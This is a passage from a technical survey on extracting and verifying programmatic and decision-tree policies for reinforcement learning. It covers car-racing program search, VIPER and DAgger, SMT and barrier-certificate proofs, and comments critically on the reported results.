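This distance is easier to search on than the reward. The reward adds up the effects of a long series of actions, so a small change to one coefficient can crash the car and lose the reward from the rest of the lap. The total also doesn't show which action was at fault. The distance compares the two policies one action at a time on recorded inputs, so computing it requires no driving. Within one branch of a template, the output is a weighted sum, so a small change in a coefficient changes the distance only slightly. The search still uses the reward to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop, because the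 closest imitation may not be the best program in the sketch.

Step 4 matters because a good driver's lap contains few examples of recovering from a mistake. If a candidate program steers towards a wall, it gets sensor readings that never occurred when the network was driving, so the original record doesn't show how to respond. The remedy comes from DAgger, an earlier algorithm for imitation learning. As in CEGIS, each candidate's behaviour supplies new examples, but here the "correct" answers come from a network that may be wrong.

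### Lap times and the value of the oracle

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and gave each version twelve hours to find a program that could finish a race. The average lap times, in minutes and seconds, were:

| Method | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Full program search | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Sketch without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
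| No neural oracle | 2:07.09 | none found |
| No added histories | none found | none found |
| No sketch | none found | none found |

The programs were 13% slower than the network on the easy track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The PID controllers accounted for most of the programs' performance, since allowing conditions saved only 0.04 seconds on the easy track and about six seconds on Aalborg. Without the oracle, the search found a program only for the easy track, and its laps took twice as long.

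That last result applies to one search method, and others have since worked without a neural oracle. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), a coding agent proposes the structure of a policy, and a symbolic search guided by reward tries every way of filling the holes. Across 14 games, this combination did better than either part alone.

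Verma and colleagues also tried fitting the program's numerical parameters with a solver. For each recorded history, they gave it a constraint requiring the program's output to match the network's within a fixed error. The solver then maximized the total weight of the constraints it satisfied. This did not scale to continuous actions such as steering, but it beat Bayesian optimization on three simple control games with two or three possible actions. On the cart-pole game, where the maximum score is 200 and 195 counts as solved, the solver's program scored 183, compared with 143 for Bayesian optimization and 198 for the network. The cart-pole program printed in the paper compares the sum of recent cart positions with the pole's speed of rotation and does not use the pole's angle.

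### Smoothness, blocked sensors and new tracks

The racing programs steered much more gently than the network. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network; on Aalborg, it was 0.25 and 0.90.

One test simulated faulty sensors by randomly blocking the readings of engine speed and track position, the two on which the programs depend. With each reading blocked half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the program drove 1,477 metres and the network 71. At 90% blocking, the program drove 200 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 287 on Aalborg, while the network drove no more than 20 on either track.

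The programs finished on four tracks that neither policy had seen in training, and the network crashed on all four. The program trained on CG-Speedway-1 lapped CG Track 2 in 1:41 and E-Road in 1:52. The network crashed after 1,608 metres on CG Track 2 and 1,902 metres on E-Road. The program trained on Aalborg lapped Alpine 2 in 3:17 and Ruudskogen in 3:20.

### What the authors verified

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property. The first is smoothness: if engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, two successive acceleration commands differ by at most 0.49. A reader can check this bound by hand from the program above. The derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293 and the proportional term by 0.024. Crossing the edge of the central strip changes the target and adds 0.161. These sum to 0.478, and the integral term adds almost nothing.

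They give a similar bound for steering, under which a total change of less than 0.006 in TrackPos changes the command by at most 0.11. Neither printed steering program satisfies it. If TrackPos has been 0 for several readings and then becomes 0.005, the Aalborg program's command changes by (0.97 + 0.05 + 49.98) × 0.005 = 0.255, and the other program's by 0.237. Either the bound or the printed coefficients must be wrong.

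The second kind of property limits the program's outputs for all plausible sensor readings. Acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and steering between −101.08 and 101.08. The steering limit is large because it allows for the car jumping from one extreme of the position sensor's range to the other between two readings. The paper concedes that these limits are of little use in TORCS, which clips the commands to a much smaller range.

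These properties describe the program's response to a given series of readings, so they don't rule out a crash. Proving that the car stays on the track would also require a model of the environment. The proofs do show that standard tools could verify the programs. The network had three layers of 600 nodes plus some smaller ones, while Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, had been tested only on networks up to 300 nodes wide.

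### Letting the program and the network improve each other

Imitating a fixed network has two weaknesses. The network may behave in ways that no program in the sketch can reproduce, and it may not have learned to drive at all. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both with a method called PROPEL, which trains a network to correct the current program. The combined policy is

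h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small positive number. The update step holds π fixed and trains f by reinforcement learning so that the sum earns more reward. The projection step then searches for a new program that imitates the sum, using the same kind of search as before, and this program becomes the next π. Since each correction is small, the combined policy stays fairly close to something that a program can express.

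The authors prove that, after T rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best program by at most a constant times

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here ε is the imitation error, and σ and β are the noise and bias in the estimates of which way to change the policy. The imitation errors therefore do not build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy (roughly, that its only local minimum is the best one), which is a strong assumption for car racing.

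The experiments used 25 training runs per method on each of five tracks. The table gives the median time for the best lap in a three-lap race, in seconds, and the share of runs that ended in a crash:

| Track | Neural network | Imitation of a fixed network | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) |
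| Ruudskogen | crashed (68%) | crashed (68%) | 124.6 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | crashed (92%) | crashed (92%) | 256.6 (16%) |

The older method's programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, as one would expect if a program cannot learn to finish a lap from a network that never does. PROPEL crashed much less, but it started from a simple handwritten PID controller, which took 313 seconds to lap G-Track but never crashed on any of the five tracks. PROPEL's reliability on the hardest tracks depended on this controller. When it started from a trained network instead, it crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, no better than the network alone.

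Imitation alone can lose much of a network's performance. In a test on swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright, the average score was −133 for the network, −436 for the program that imitated it and −188 for PROPEL's program, where closer to zero is better. For car racing, the solver Z3 verified a smoothness property of one acceleration program in 0.49 seconds.

They then raced each policy on the four tracks it had not trained on, which gives 20 combinations. Judged by the median run, PROPEL's programs finished in 10 of these and the networks in 2. The networks were faster in both cases where they finished. The comparison again gave the programs an advantage, because they started from a controller that could already complete all five tracks and the networks started without one.

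### Do programs generalize better?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the 2018 programs had coped with new tracks because they drove slowly. A network optimizes its reward more thoroughly, so on an easy track it learns to drive at a speed that is fatal on sharper bends. To test this, they changed the reward used to train the network. At each step it is

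β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments had β = 1, and the new ones had β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward reduces to V(β − |d|), so driving faster pays only while the car is within β of the centre. Halving β halves the width of that strip.

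With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easy training track. Of those 13, about three quarters also finished on CG Track 2 and 69% on E-Road, where all the original networks had crashed. Four of 15 networks learned to complete Aalborg, and all four also finished on Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. A neural network can therefore generalize in this benchmark, and the 2018 result does not show that programs have an inherent advantage.

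The rerun does not show that the programs and the networks are equally reliable. Of the 30 networks, more than half never learned their training track, and only about a third could drive both that track and CG Track 2. The figures for the programs come from three runs in 2018, and Rajabpour and colleagues did not retrain any programs with the cautious reward. Speed is also only a partial explanation. The 2018 program was faster than the cautious networks on the easy training track (1:01 against 1:17) and slightly faster on both of its test tracks, yet it did not crash. Among the policies trained on Aalborg, the networks were faster on all three tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would stop generalizing if the search optimized them better, but this is untested.

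Rajabpour and colleagues found stronger evidence in Karel, a set of tasks in which a robot moves around a grid. Earlier work had compared networks that saw the whole grid with programs that could sense only the neighbouring cells. After training on grids of at most 12 × 12, those networks scored at most 0.01 out of 1 on each of the five tasks at 100 × 100. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the programs' local sensors and a record of its own last action. It scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks at that size, and the programs scored 1.00 on two. Both did very badly on the fifth task. These programs came from LEAPS, which searches a learned space of programs, and were not the best available. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) reports better results from hill climbing, a search that repeatedly makes small changes to the program itself.

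Results were mixed on a parking task, in which the car has to leave a space between two others and the gap is narrower in the test than in training. Networks solved 86% of the training cases and 18% of the test cases, while programs solved 26% and 16%. The programs' success rate fell less, but mainly because it was already low in training. However, 2 of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

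Rajabpour and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would require something networks find hard to learn, such as keeping a queue of places to explore. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall is not enough. They used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outwards from the start, and solved every test maze at both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100. Networks with a memory scored about 0.1 out of 1. However, the problem was set up for an agent that senses only the cells around it, while the winning program looks up the positions of the goal and every wall. Rajabpour and colleagues had criticized the same kind of mismatch in inputs in the Karel experiments, but here it favours the program.

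A later version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, replaces the comparison between programs and networks with two conditions for generalization. The set of policies under consideration must include one that generalizes, and the search must be able to find it. A good sketch helps with the second condition by ruling out many policies that work only on the training track. Fewer inputs and a more cautious reward can do the same for a network, so the racing and Karel results are better evidence for restricting a policy than for writing it as a program. Programs are also easier to verify, but the same restrictions may narrow that advantage too. The Karel networks that generalized had hidden layers of 32 units, far narrower than the racing network that Verma and colleagues found too large to verify.

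## Decision trees extracted from neural networks and then verified

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for turning a trained neural network into a decision tree. Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees for the sake of verification, because existing solvers handle them well. Verma and colleagues had instead chosen their grammar to suit driving and then proved what they could about the resulting program.

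A decision tree policy is a set of nested if-statements. Each internal node compares one state variable with a fixed threshold, and each leaf specifies an action. The smallest useful tree has three nodes (one comparison and two leaves), such as "if the pole leans left, push left; otherwise, push right". As a sketch, a tree has the grammar "an action, or an if-statement that chooses between two smaller trees", and its holes are the state variables, thresholds and actions. Trees can be as large as a task requires, but they are hard to train by trial and error. An older method that trains them this way scored only 104 out of 200 at cart-pole after 200,000 practice runs, so VIPER trains the tree to imitate a neural network instead.

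### Imitation and compounding mistakes

VIPER builds on DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Verma and colleagues used to teach their programs to recover from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculate how much worse than an expert a copy can do if it trains only on the expert's own runs. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. At each step, the copy has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. It may then face states it has never seen and go wrong at every remaining step. The extra penalty can therefore reach T²ε, and on some problems it does grow this fast. For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 40.

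DAgger limits the damage with the same loop as the car-racing search. It trains each new copy on a growing record of the states that earlier copies reached and the expert's action in each state. After a set number of rounds, it returns the copy that performs best in validation.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the copies satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

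where J is the expected total cost of a run. Here ε is the smallest error that any single policy of the permitted kind could achieve on the states the copies visited. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than T²ε.

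### Weighting states by what a mistake would cost

Cart-pole is a task of the second kind, because all later reward is lost once the pole falls. DAgger still counts every disagreement equally, so a tree with few nodes will use them on the states that come up most often, even if the choice of action there hardly matters.

Many trained networks can supply the missing information. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and following the oracle from then on, and let V(s) be the same total when the oracle also chooses the first action. VIPER gives each state the weight

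w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taking the minimum over all actions a

which is the most that a single wrong action could cost there.

An example with two states and invented numbers shows the effect. In state A, the ball is far away. The oracle moves left, which is worth 100, while moving right is worth 99. In state B, the ball is about to land just to the right of the paddle, and moving right is worth 100 while moving left is worth 0. The weights are therefore 1 for A and 100 for B. The record contains A 90 times and B 10 times, and the tree is a single leaf, so it must choose the same action in both states. Choosing "left" matches the oracle in 90% of the record but loses 10 × 100 = 1,000 points. Choosing "right" matches it in only 10% but loses 90 × 1 = 90 points.

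VIPER trains its trees with unmodified CART, a standard algorithm that adds one comparison at a time, choosing the one that best separates the actions. Before each round of training, VIPER draws a new dataset from the record, picking each entry with probability proportional to its weight. In the example, B would make up 1,000/1,090, or 92%, of the draws. If the network gives only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q.

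The corresponding bound is

J(copy) ≤ J(oracle) + Tε + a constant, ignoring logarithmic factors

The factor u is gone, but ε now measures weighted errors, so a mistake that loses a lot of reward still counts in full. A copy that is right in the critical states has a small ε even if it often disagrees with the oracle elsewhere. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which the policy "always go left" disagrees with the oracle in only one state but gets no reward, while "always go right" disagrees almost everywhere and gets within one point of the maximum. The theorem holds for Q-DAgger, which applies the same weights to a learner whose training problem is convex. VIPER uses the same idea to train a tree, but that problem is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply.

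In their experiments, the weights made the trees much smaller. The test was the Atari game Pong, in which scores run from −21 to 21. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Later work has not consistently found this advantage. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of equal size played about equally well. They suggest that their result may differ because of their oracle, the richer comparisons their trees could make, or the way they limited the trees' size. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), a much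 larger comparison of about 40,000 extracted policies, reports that Q-DAgger did best on Atari games and plain DAgger did best on simulated robots. On the robots and on simple control tasks, DAgger clearly beat copying only the expert's own runs. The evidence for collecting states from the copy's own runs is therefore stronger than the evidence for Q-DAgger's weights.

### From a tree to linear constraints

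Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a list of inequalities. Take this invented controller for the upright pendulum:

```
if angle <= 0 then
    if velocity <= 10 then push right
    else do nothing
else push left
```

The tree pushes right exactly when angle ≤ 0 and velocity ≤ 10. Within that region the action is constant, so if the environment model is linear, the next state is a linear function of the current one. One time step of the system then becomes three cases, one per leaf, each made up of linear equations and inequalities that an SMT solver can work with directly.

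Like decision trees, many neural networks divide the state space into linear pieces. A tree with 16 leaves gives a solver 16 cases per time step, but a network with 600 units may give it up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, because each unit can be on or off.

### A proof that a Pong player never loses

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player slides a paddle along the bottom. The state consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball.

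The network and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it each played 50 perfect games of 250 steps. A proof that the tree never loses has to cover games of unlimited length. The proof uses the claim that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The same claim then applies from wherever the ball returns, so the ball keeps returning forever. A missed ball never comes back, so the tree cannot lose. This argument is also inductive, but it allows the ball to leave the upper half temporarily, whereas a single-step inductive invariant requires the system to stay inside the set at every step.

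The figure of 40 comes from assuming that the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel 20 units down and 20 back up. Without this minimum, a ball moving almost horizontally could take any length of time to return.

Write U(t) for "the ball is in the upper half at step t" and M(t) for "step t follows the rules of the game and the tree". The claim is then

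U(0) and M(1) and … and M(40) ⇒ U(1) or U(2) or … or U(40)

Every part is a combination of linear inequalities. The authors gave the negation to the solver Z3, which looked for a game that starts in the upper half, obeys the rules and does not return in time. (In the paper's formula for M, the cases are alternatives joined by "or". Since each case has the form "if the state is in this region, then …", that formula would be true of any movement at all. The cases have to hold together.)

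Z3 found such a game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network handles this start, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it fails on others.

They repaired the failure in two ways. One repair added a comparison at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had gone wrong. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained. Only the first repair corrects the controller, since the second keeps the faulty controller and makes the game easier. In both cases, a person read the counterexample and proposed the next candidate, steps that CEGIS automates.

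### Robustness, balance and stability

The decision tree for the real Atari game was checked for robustness, a property that can be verified without equations of motion. The tree had 769 nodes and achieved a perfect score of 21. A policy is ε-robust at a state if changing each number in the state by up to ε never changes the policy's action. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the nearest state that leads to that leaf, and the smallest of these distances gives ε. At five randomly chosen states, ε was between 0.5 and 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds.

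On a neural policy at the same five states, the network verifier Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also located ε only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. In a 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about policies from timings like these, because the programs that verify trees and networks are so different. Robustness is also a weak property, since a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust but loses every point.

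The tree's inputs are quantities such as the ball's position and velocity, which another program extracts from the screen image, so a proof about the tree would not cover errors in that extraction. Bastani and colleagues consider using these inputs reasonable, since most proofs need equations of motion written in terms of such quantities anyway.

The second task was a version of cart-pole in which the cart moves steadily to the right. A tree with three nodes achieved the full score of 200, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps. The proof replaces the true equations with a linear approximation, which is good as long as the pole is nearly upright. The paper gives no bound on the approximation's error.

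The third check was for stability, which means that the system settles at its target rather than just staying upright. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. For a single number s that changes at the rate −s + s³, the function s² works because its rate of change is −2s²(1 − s²), which is negative when s is between −1 and 1 but not 0. So s approaches 0 from any starting value in that range, which is called a region of attraction.

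Neither the original cart-pole network nor its tree was stable, because the reward had only required the pole to stay up. The stability experiment therefore used a different oracle, a standard method from control theory that computes its actions from the equations of motion. The new tree again had three nodes, but each leaf could hold a linear formula instead of a fixed action. A degree-5 Taylor approximation replaced the equations of motion with polynomials, so that a solver could search for a Lyapunov function by writing the required expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. In 3.9 seconds, the solver certified a region that includes every state whose four variables are all within 0.03 of zero. A search that checked points one by one ran for over ten minutes and covered 10⁻¹⁵ of that volume.

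The proof uses only the leaf that contains the target, so it verifies one linear formula rather than the whole tree. The paper defines the region of attraction as the overlap between that formula's region and the states the tree sends to that leaf. But a system that starts in the overlap can enter states handled by the other leaf on its way to the target, and the proof does not cover what happens there. A sound version would shrink the formula's region until it contains only states the tree sends to the target's leaf.

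### What a ten-step proof can miss

A cart-pole run lasts 200 steps, so a ten-step proof covers 5% of it. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters in *VESPA*. They used VIPER to extract 21 new trees, with limits of 2 to 128 leaves, for the standard task, in which the cart must also stay within a fixed stretch of track. The three best trees each scored at least 490 out of 500 and passed a ten-step check, but none of the 21 passed a 200-step check. For 20 of them, sampling 100 million starting states found actual failures within 200 steps. One of the three best failed from only 12 of those starting states.

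Their verifier tracks sets of states instead of calling an SMT solver. It starts with a box that contains every starting state and cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that the tree assigns a single action to each piece. For each piece, it computes a new box large enough to contain every next state, then repeats the process. This avoids the linear approximation. A "safe" verdict is a proof because the boxes contain every state the system can reach, but they are also slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

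VESPA attempts automatic repair, which Bastani and colleagues had proposed as future work. It traces each failing box back in time and starts half of the new training runs from the states found there. König and colleagues applied this method to trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for the same procedure with ordinary starting states. The average score fell from 496 to 423. No tree reached 200 proven steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

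The method did better on a task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A tree counted as safe if it always reached the top within 200 steps, and none of the original trees did. Retraining with counterexamples produced a tree with a complete proof of safety in 53 of 60 attempts, compared with 46 of 60 without them. Both VESPA and VIPER check a finished policy, and neither makes a proof of safety for unlimited time part of the search.

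### Better trees than imitation finds

As with the racing programs, the closest imitation may not be the best small tree. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, measured the loss by computing the best tree directly. Their method works on problems with finitely many states and known probabilities. Its main variables x(s, a) measure how often the policy takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less. The solver maximizes

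Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to a balance rule for every state s:

Σ x(s, a) over all a = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a, s) x(s′, a) over all s′ and a

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The rule requires the policy to leave each state as often as it enters it. Further constraints, with yes-or-no variables for the thresholds and leaves, allow x(s, a) to exceed zero only if the tree chooses a in s. Given enough time, the solver finds the best tree of the chosen size and proves that no better one exists.

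The optimized trees beat VIPER's on eight of 13 small problems, tied on three and lost on two, with at most seven comparisons per tree and a two-hour limit. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven problems, and on eight its tree came close to the best policy of any size.

Imitation can waste a small tree's leaves on states the tree never reaches. In one problem, a robot crosses a slippery 12 × 12 grid full of holes. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the optimized tree 0.68. The oracle often travels through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy what the oracle does there. The small tree never reaches that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on its own route. Weighting does not fix this, because a mistake on the right-hand side would greatly lower the score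 of a robot that went there.

Direct optimization needs the full list of states and probabilities, while VIPER needs only a simulator and an oracle. On noughts and crosses, which has 2,424 states, the optimized tree scored 0.43 after two hours and VIPER's scored 0.80. *SPOT* (2025) also argues for optimizing trees directly for reward instead of relying on a teacher.

### Trees for teams

If VIPER handles each of several cooperating agents separately, it trains each tree as if the teammates will act like their networks, but in use the teammates are also small trees that make mistakes of their own. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows all the trees together, one level at a time. At each stage, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees would do and discards training examples that too few of the agents would get right.

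In one test, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which is the real one. When the trees were extracted separately, both relied mostly on the position of the real target, whereas joint extraction usually led each defender to concentrate on a different target. The jointly trained defenders succeeded 44 percentage points more often against a range of adversaries. All the trees in these experiments had at most six levels of comparisons.

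In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) extracted decision trees from the neural networks of drones that search a 20 × 20 grid and send each other messages, then verified the trees. With five drones, each tree had about 1,800 comparisons and agreed with its network 97.9% of the time. They checked 18 requirements using PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in finite random models, and 16 held. The chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

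Bastani and colleagues meant the tree to replace the network, but Farooq and Iqbal want their result to apply to the network itself, so the small disagreements compound again. Over 200 steps with a 2.1% chance of disagreement at each, their bound on the network's collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. They acknowledge that this bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. They rely instead on simulations of the networks, in which 0.2% of runs had a collision.

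The figures for the trees are estimates too, because the model of how neighbouring drones behave comes from sampled runs. For seven drones, the paper allows an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total. It states that the collision risk would still be well below 1%, but adding 1.68 points to its estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%.

### Trees that a person can read

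A solver can check a tree with 1,800 comparisons, but few people could read one. Kohler and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to VIPER, whose perfect Pong player has 384 comparisons. In their 2025 paper, they add that node counts can also mislead, because a person working out a single action follows only one path, which would take about nine comparisons if the Pong tree were balanced. They therefore measure both the time to compute one action and the length of the whole policy written as a plain program.

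INTERPRETER, a 2024 method, keeps trees short by letting a node test the difference between two numbers, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. An ordinary tree can only approximate this test with a series of thresholds on single numbers. The difference test is still a linear inequality, so a solver can handle it in the same way as an ordinary threshold. With at most 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the networks they were extracted from on six of eight Atari games.

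Short trees are also easy to correct. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for bringing them to the surface, and the trained policy largely ignored them. The researchers added one line to a 32-node tree to make the player move up after picking up a diver. The share of games with at least one diver rescued rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

Some control tasks are hard to reduce to a small decision tree. VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" robot almost as well as its network did. INTERPRETER matched its own network on that robot with no more than 64 nodes, but failed on two others, a walker and a one-legged hopper.

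## Synthesizing a controller together with its proof of safety

VIPER calls a solver only once the tree is finished, whereas Zhu and colleagues made the proof part of the search. Their problem is to find

P* = arg max d(π, P), over all programs P that fit the sketch and are provably safe in the environment model

where π is the neural oracle and d measures how closely the program's actions match the network's (a higher score means a closer match). The racing search of Verma and colleagues also looked for a close imitation, but had no condition about safety. "Safe" has the same meaning as in the pendulum's specification, with no time limit.

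Nobody can list the provably safe programs, because each one needs its own proof. The method therefore uses one search to look for coefficients that make the program act like the network, and another to look for a proof that the resulting program, now held fixed, is safe. An outer loop determines what happens when the proof search fails.

### Fitting a linear sketch

The sketch for the pendulum is one line long:

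```
def P[θ1, θ2](η, ω): return θ1 × η + θ2 × ω
```

Here η is the angle from upright, ω is the angular velocity, and the holes are the coefficients θ1 and θ2. A formula this simple cannot reproduce everything a network does. Zhu and colleagues expect it to be enough for safety, which they think can be achieved with a simpler policy than good performance requires. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently.

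The search for the coefficients works as follows:

1. Set every coefficient to 0.
2. Draw a random direction δ, with one random number for each coefficient.
3. Run the program in the simulator with coefficients θ + νδ, and again with θ − νδ, where ν is a small positive number.
4. Score both sets of runs. Each state costs the squared difference between the program's action and the network's, except that an unsafe state costs a large fixed penalty instead.
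5. Move the coefficients towards the better score: θ ← θ + α × (score with θ + νδ − score with θ − νδ) / ν × δ, where α sets the size of the step.
6. Go back to step 2 until the coefficients settle.

As an invented example, suppose the state is a single number s, the network's action is −3s, and the program is θ × s. Suppose also that the squares of the visited states add up to 1 in both runs. With θ = 0, ν = 0.1 and δ = 1, the search tries θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, which score −(3.1)² = −9.61 and −(2.9)² = −8.41. The first score minus the second, divided by ν, is −12, so with α = 0.05, θ moves from 0 to −0.6, a fifth of the way to the network's −3.

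The search needs only the scores, not a formula for how they depend on the coefficients. It also collects states from the program's own runs, as DAgger does. The penalty steers the search away from coefficients that let the pendulum fall, but it applies only to states that came up in the simulation, so it doesn't prove that the program is safe in any other state.

For the pendulum the search returned

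−12.05η − 5.87ω

When the pendulum leans right and is still moving right, the controller pushes it hard to the left. One degree of lean adds about twice as much to the push as one degree per second of motion.

### Barrier certificates

To prove that this program never lets the pendulum fall, Zhu and colleagues look for an inductive invariant in the form of a barrier certificate. This is a function E that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

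- Safety: E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- Start: E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- Step: E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one time step.

E is at or below zero at the start of every run and never increases along it, so it stays at or below zero. E is positive in every unsafe state, so no run can reach one. The inductive invariant is the set of states where E(s) ≤ 0.

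A one-dimensional system is simple enough to check by hand. Let the next state be

s′ = s + 0.1(s + a)

Without a controller, a is 0 and s grows by 10% per step. Call a state unsafe if |s| ≥ 2, and let the system start anywhere with |s| ≤ 0.5. From 0.5 it would reach an unsafe state in 15 steps. Now take the controller a = −3s, which gives s′ = s + 0.1(−2s) = 0.8s, and try E(s) = s² − 1. In an unsafe state, s² is at least 4, so E is at least 3. In a starting state, s² is at most 0.25, so E is at most −0.75. For the step condition,

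E(s′) − E(s) = 0.64s² − s² = −0.36s²

which is never positive. The controller is safe for unlimited time, and the invariant is the interval from −1 to 1.

The same E works for many other controllers. With a = −ks, the next state is (1.1 − 0.1k)s, so the step condition holds for every k from 1 to 21. A smaller k is too weak to stop the growth, and a larger one pushes the state past zero to a point farther from zero than where it started.

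Barrier certificates come from control theory. Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* proposed them as a way to avoid computing which states a system can reach. Unlike VESPA, they don't need a growing collection of boxes. In one of the paper's examples, a polynomial of degree 4 proved the system safe. Following the reachable states forward for any finite time could not have proved this exactly. A barrier certificate resembles a Lyapunov function, but it proves safety instead of stability.

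For the pendulum, the certificate's invariant is much smaller than the set of states within the 90° limits, presumably because some of those states lead to a fall. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the limits to 30° and 30° per second, the old invariant overlapped the new unsafe states. They kept the network and synthesized a new program with a smaller invariant. In their experience, synthesizing a new program is much easier than training a new network.

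### Finding the certificate

Someone still has to find E. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a second sketching problem, in which the user chooses the form of E and a solver fills in the numbers. The form is a polynomial with a limit on its degree. For the pendulum with a limit of 4, the invariant sketch is

E(η, ω) = c₀η⁴ + c₁η³ω + c₂η²ω² + c₃ηω³ + c₄ω⁴ + c₅η³ + … + c₁₄ ≤ 0

with one unknown coefficient for each of the 15 products of η and ω up to degree 4, including the constant.

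The three conditions look difficult because they must hold for infinitely many states. They are simple in another respect. For any one state, η and ω are known numbers, so E is a weighted sum of the unknown coefficients and each condition is a linear inequality in them. Each inequality cuts the space of possible coefficients along a flat boundary and keeps one side. Whatever survives all the cuts is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two solutions consists of solutions. In the one-dimensional example, s² − 0.5 and s² − 3 are both certificates, and so is their average, s² − 1.75. Optimization over a convex set has no false summits where a search can get stuck. (The paper calls E itself convex, but its footnote proves this property of the set of certificates.)

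This works only because the program is already fixed. If k in the controller a = −ks and c in the certificate E = cs² − 1 were both unknown, the step condition would contain the product c × (1.1 − 0.1k)², and the set of solutions would no longer generally be convex. This is why the controller and the certificate are found in separate searches.

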